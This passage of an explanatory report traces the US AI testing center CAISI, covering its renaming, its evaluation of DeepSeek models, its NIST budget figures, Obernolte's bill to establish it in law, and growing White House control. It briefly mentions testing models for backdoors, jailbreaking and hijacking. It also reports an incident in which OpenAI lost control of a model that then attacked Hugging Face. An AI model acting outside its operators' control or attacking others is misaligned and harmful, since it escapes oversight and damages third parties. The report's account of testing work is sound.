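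CAISI was to work on evaluation methods and joint assessments with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. This list of partners leaned toward defense and intelligence, whereas the institute's earlier project was meant to help other agencies adopt AI responsibly.

Most of the new work concerned foreign AI. CAISI would compare American systems with those of "adversaries", track the adoption of foreign models and assess the state of international competition. It would also check adversaries' systems for security flaws, foreign influence and hidden malicious behavior, including backdoors, which let outsiders secretly gain access or control.

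Abroad, CAISI would defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments and help secure American dominance of international AI standards. Before it was renamed, the institute had worked with allied governments and planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on their models jointly with its British counterpart. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* singled out the opposition to foreign regulation as a new role. The change gave a measurement agency that other countries trust for its neutrality a role in trade policy, which could make them less willing to accept its judgments of foreign products.

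Lutnick's statement did not mention some earlier subjects, including fairness, discrimination and the safety of AI in general. It also did not mention watermarking, which marks AI-made content so that people can recognize it. In March 2024 Kelly had described watermarking as a focus of the institute.

### A new name or a new purpose?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had asked Congress in 2024 to increase the institute's funding, welcomed the announcement. Its president, Brad Carson, called it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carson pointed to the institute's continued testing of models and security flaws, and to support from both parties. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* similarly said that the body's primary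 role appeared "more or less the same". Carson's group wanted CAISI to survive and receive more money, so it had good reason to emphasize what the administration had kept. Even so, the institute's survival was notable, because reports three months earlier had said it was finished.

Carvao took the opposite view in July. He saw the new name as a sign of "a deeper change in national priorities", from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and global competitiveness "above all". The tasks concerning foreign competitors and foreign regulation support his view. The tests for biological and chemical dangers fit it less well, because a government that put speed above all else would have had little reason to keep them.

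The administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, gave NIST a role in many of its recommended actions, according to the Department of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence* page. The most visible result for CAISI was work on foreign models. According to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, the plan aimed to assess the capabilities and risks of foreign AI while securing American leadership.

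CAISI published such an assessment in September. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on nearly all of them. The gaps were largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best. DeepSeek's models were also far more vulnerable to hijacking, in which an attacker takes over a system working for someone else, and to jailbreaking, in which a user gets around a model's safeguards. They repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

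The institute would have done much of this under its old name, since jailbreaking and hijacking are standard subjects of red-teaming and testing for them requires the same skills. But NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also judged the models on cost and adoption, which are more relevant to market competition than to danger. Lutnick credited the AI Action Plan for the evaluation and said that it showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", GovConExec reported. The tests may have been sound, but Lutnick, whose job as Commerce Secretary includes promoting American products, was using them to discourage people from buying a rival's.

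Carvao was therefore right that the purpose had changed, although the methods had changed much less. CAISI also worked on more than Chinese models. NIST's list of CAISI publications includes work on measurement science and an international network's paper on evaluation practices. When NIST later reopened the institute's old consortium to new members, it also restarted the consortium's task group on chemical and biological security.

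Carson had added that lawmakers now needed to give CAISI "sufficient resources and authority". Lutnick's statement provided neither. CAISI now also had to assess foreign AI and foreign regulation, but there was still no law establishing it, and NIST's budget request included no increase to pay for the extra work.

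## Flat funding and proposals to raise it, 2026

President Trump signed NIST's fiscal 2026 appropriation on 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). Nearly four months of the fiscal year had passed by then, including a record-long government shutdown. The bill passed with bipartisan support, by 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate. Congress gave NIST $1,847.1 million, more than twice what the administration had requested.

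In the explanatory statement for fiscal year 2026, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement science, including up to $10 million through CAISI. The $10 million limit was the same as in the two previous years, and CAISI had no guaranteed minimum.

NIST's own increase was also much smaller than the total suggests. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from a June 2026 budget presentation by Szakal and a colleague:

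| | Fiscal 2025, enacted | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, requested | Fiscal 2027, House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Earmarks for research and construction | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| NIST's own buildings | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

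Congress increased NIST's budget by a net $690.1 million in fiscal 2026. Earmarks made up $663.2 million of that, and funding for NIST's buildings rose by $40.2 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill* emphasized that Congress had refused to cut research by $150 million, but the laboratory account, which pays for CAISI, still shrank slightly, by $13.3 million.

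Within that account, AI did comparatively well. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $51.0 million for AI in fiscal 2025 and $56.0 million in fiscal 2026. AI positions rose from 81 to 93, while the research account as a whole lost 225 positions. But NIST committed only $38.2 million to AI in fiscal 2025, about three quarters of what it had. It carried the rest over and expected to commit $70.0 million in 2026. The hiring freeze and the departures of 2025 probably explain much of the delay. It is unknown how much of the unspent money was CAISI's.

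The same accounts show that NIST received $5.7 million from the General Services Administration for IT modernization in fiscal 2024 and $4.3 million in fiscal 2025. Together these make up the institute's full $10 million award from the Technology Modernization Fund. NIST lists no such transfer for 2026 or 2027, so CAISI could no longer count on that money to supplement its allowance.

### The request for fiscal 2027

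In April 2026 the administration requested an additional $16.1 million and 34 positions for CAISI, which would bring its funding to $27 million. This was the only increase in NIST's request. A year earlier, the administration had requested no increase for any NIST program.

NIST put CAISI's existing budget at $11 million, although Congress had allowed it at most $10 million. The difference is probably an adjustment for inflation. NIST added $0.947 million to its AI budget for rising costs, and this amount, the $10 million allowance and the proposed increase of $16.053 million add up to exactly $27 million. Szakal's slides show CAISI growing from $11 million to $28 million, an increase of $17.0 million. That increase already includes the inflation adjustment, so the slides appear to count it twice. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for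 a July hearing, also gives the total as $27 million.

About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid tests of what American and foreign AI systems can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". CAISI can measure how often a model repeats a false claim, as it did with DeepSeek's models, but deciding which values count as American is a political judgment that a measurement agency has no special competence to make.

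With the increase, NIST planned to publish eight evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027 and twelve a year from 2029, compared with four and five without it. CAISI's budget would grow to almost two and a half times its size, while its published output would at first double. The number of reports is a crude measure of output, because a thorough test for dangerous biological knowledge counts the same as a brief comparison of two chatbots.

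The new positions included five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists, four research engineers and two senior specialists in offensive cybersecurity. Nearly all the technical posts carried salaries of about $144,000 or $169,000. NIST expected the posts to be filled for only part of the first year, when pay and benefits would cost $5.1 million. Most of the rest was for contracts, outside services, equipment and communications. The request does not list computing power separately, although testing large models can require a lot of it.

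The administration proposed to cut NIST's other laboratory work. The budget for quantum science would fall 32% and the budget for biotechnology 35% from inflation-adjusted 2026 levels. The biotechnology cut fits poorly with the plan to have CAISI test models for biological threats, since CAISI would naturally consult NIST's biologists. NIST did not propose to abolish any of the biologists' 150 positions, but the biologists would have had much less money for research.

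### What Congress has proposed

On 21 April, 26 organizations asked House appropriators to raise funding for NIST and CAISI, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories included Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Public Knowledge and the software company Workday. They argued that any federal system of AI governance would need reliable tests and standards, and cited the administration's own AI Action Plan in support. The coalition was much smaller than in 2024, and Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI did not sign this time. The letter did not propose a figure.

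The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill on 13 May by 32 votes to 28, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill would keep the manufacturing program that the administration wanted to abolish. It would provide $725.4 million for the laboratories, slightly less than the administration requested and 14% less than in fiscal 2026. The NIST accounts in the bill text (House Appropriations Committee, 2026) include no specific amount for CAISI, though the committee's report on the bill may.

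The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) took much longer, releasing its draft on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year had begun. The text was still marked as preparation for a committee vote. Its summary of the draft, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no figure for the center. In its explanatory statement, the committee expressed support for AI research at NIST and two other science agencies. The $1.1 billion may include earmarks. If it does not, the Senate would give NIST more for its own work than the House, which provides $1,025.2 million excluding earmarks.

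The table shows what is known of the center's funding since 2024, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Request | House | Senate | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0 | Unknown | Unknown | Up to 10 |
| 2025 | Part of a 47.7 increase for AI | No separate figure | Up to the request, shared with other AI work | Up to 10 |
| 2026 | No increase; amount unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Up to 10 |
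| 2027 | 27 | No sum in bill text; report unknown | Unknown | Not settled by mid-November 2026 |

Congress avoided another shutdown on 1 October. According to a headline on the House Appropriations Committee's website, the House had sent the President a bill to prevent one. NIST has therefore most likely been operating under a continuing resolution, which would normally keep the center's ceiling at $10 million. Consistent with this, the Associated Press reported in November that the allocation was still $10 million a year.

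### Obernolte's bill

In June 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in law for the first time. The bill would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. That is twice the existing ceiling but $7 million less than the administration requested for 2027. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

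Obernolte himself called the sum "insufficient" for the responsibilities the bill would give CAISI. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. He expected to have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for a full House vote. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire, again because the right number was unclear.

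The committee's chairman, Texas Republican Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but warned against authorizing CAISI in a way that would "undermine future progress on the bill". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the $100 million. The members therefore agreed that funding should rise but postponed deciding the amount, which made a unanimous vote easier to get.

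Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave the proposal some support at the committee's hearing on 22 July. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that he told Obernolte CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". Kratsios wanted CAISI to recruit talented people for limited "tours of duty" in government, since experts in testing AI could easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop's account includes no figure from him, but Obernolte repeated that CAISI would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year".

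### How much does the center need?

The first argument for more money is that the center's duties have kept growing since Lutnick added to them in 2025. By October 2026 the center also had a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before companies release them, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). These tests have to fit developers' release schedules, so a center with few evaluators must either keep a company waiting or test less thoroughly.

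Obernolte also cited an incident that OpenAI disclosed in the week of the July hearing. The company said it had lost control of one of its models, which had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a provider of open-source AI tools. Obernolte said this underscored "the urgency of CAISI's mission". The incident is good evidence that testers need to understand what models can do without human direction, but weaker evidence for any particular budget, because nobody has shown that a larger CAISI would have caught the problem.

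Salaries are a more concrete argument. The technical posts in NIST's request pay well by most standards, but AI companies can offer far more, as Kratsios acknowledged. More money would only partly help, because federal pay rules limit what an agency can offer one employee. But it could pay for more posts, better equipment and outside contractors, which might make a period in government more attractive.

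No one has published a detailed estimate to support the $100 million. As a rough guide, the increase proposed in NIST's request works out to about $470,000 per new position, including contracts and equipment. At that rate, $100 million would pay for roughly 190 more positions than CAISI had in 2026, about twice as many as NIST's whole AI program had that year. Computing costs could reduce that number considerably. Either way, CAISI would become a different kind of organization, and NIST, which left a quarter of its AI money uncommitted in fiscal 2025, would struggle to build it in a single year.

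The House bill would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million. If CAISI received the requested $27 million of that, all other laboratory work would have about 16% less than in fiscal 2026, assuming CAISI used its full allowance that year. If CAISI received $100 million, the cut would be about 25%. Unless appropriators also enlarge the account, a generous authorization for CAISI would make it compete for money with the rest of NIST, including the measurement research the agency is known for.

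Britain started its institute with over ten times the American institute's funding. The $27 million request would be at most about a quarter of Britain's amount. Obernolte's proposed $100 million comes close to it, but he was proposing to spend that every year, while Britain's was start-up money.

Obernolte's bill could also get caught up in a larger dispute over state AI laws. He and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were drafting a broader bill that would give CAISI a legal basis, set safety rules for frontier models, and override many state AI laws. Members who agree about testing may disagree strongly about overriding state laws. Tying the CAISI proposal to the broader bill could speed it through Congress or delay it, even though no committee member had voted against it.

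### The White House takes a larger role

In about April 2026, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage CAISI with him, according to a report in The Information that Reuters summarized. CAISI also lost its director, Collin Burns, that month. If the report is right, Kratsios had been helping to run CAISI for about three months when he told Congress that it could use more money, so he was speaking partly as one of its managers and not only as the President's science adviser.

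The Senate confirmed Arvind Raman, an engineer from Purdue University, as NIST's director on 18 May, giving the agency a permanent head again. By then, two White House officials already shared management of one of the agency's most prominent programs.

CAISI received its third name in the autumn, after an order of 29 September replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), with no known change to its funding.

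On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions about AI. The report did not name the three officials, and Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the department for comment. That month Trump also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar" to coordinate federal efforts to keep the country's lead in AI.

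Leaders who work in the White House could get other agencies to cooperate with CAISI more quickly, and could take its test results directly to the people who decide how to respond. They would also be more exposed to political pressure over which results to publish and when. Companies submit their models to CAISI voluntarily, and some might hesitate if they expected political officials to see the findings before NIST's scientists had finished checking them.

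The White House could not easily take over the cost. Kratsios's office has about 33 staff and a budget of only $8 million a year, which is less than CAISI's ceiling. CAISI's testers would very likely stay on NIST's payroll even if their superiors moved. Congress could then have some say, because the fiscal 2026 act restricts how agencies reorganize or shift money between activities, and a continuing resolution would normally keep those restrictions in force. Moving three people may be too small a change to require the appropriators' approval, but moving the whole center probably would require it.
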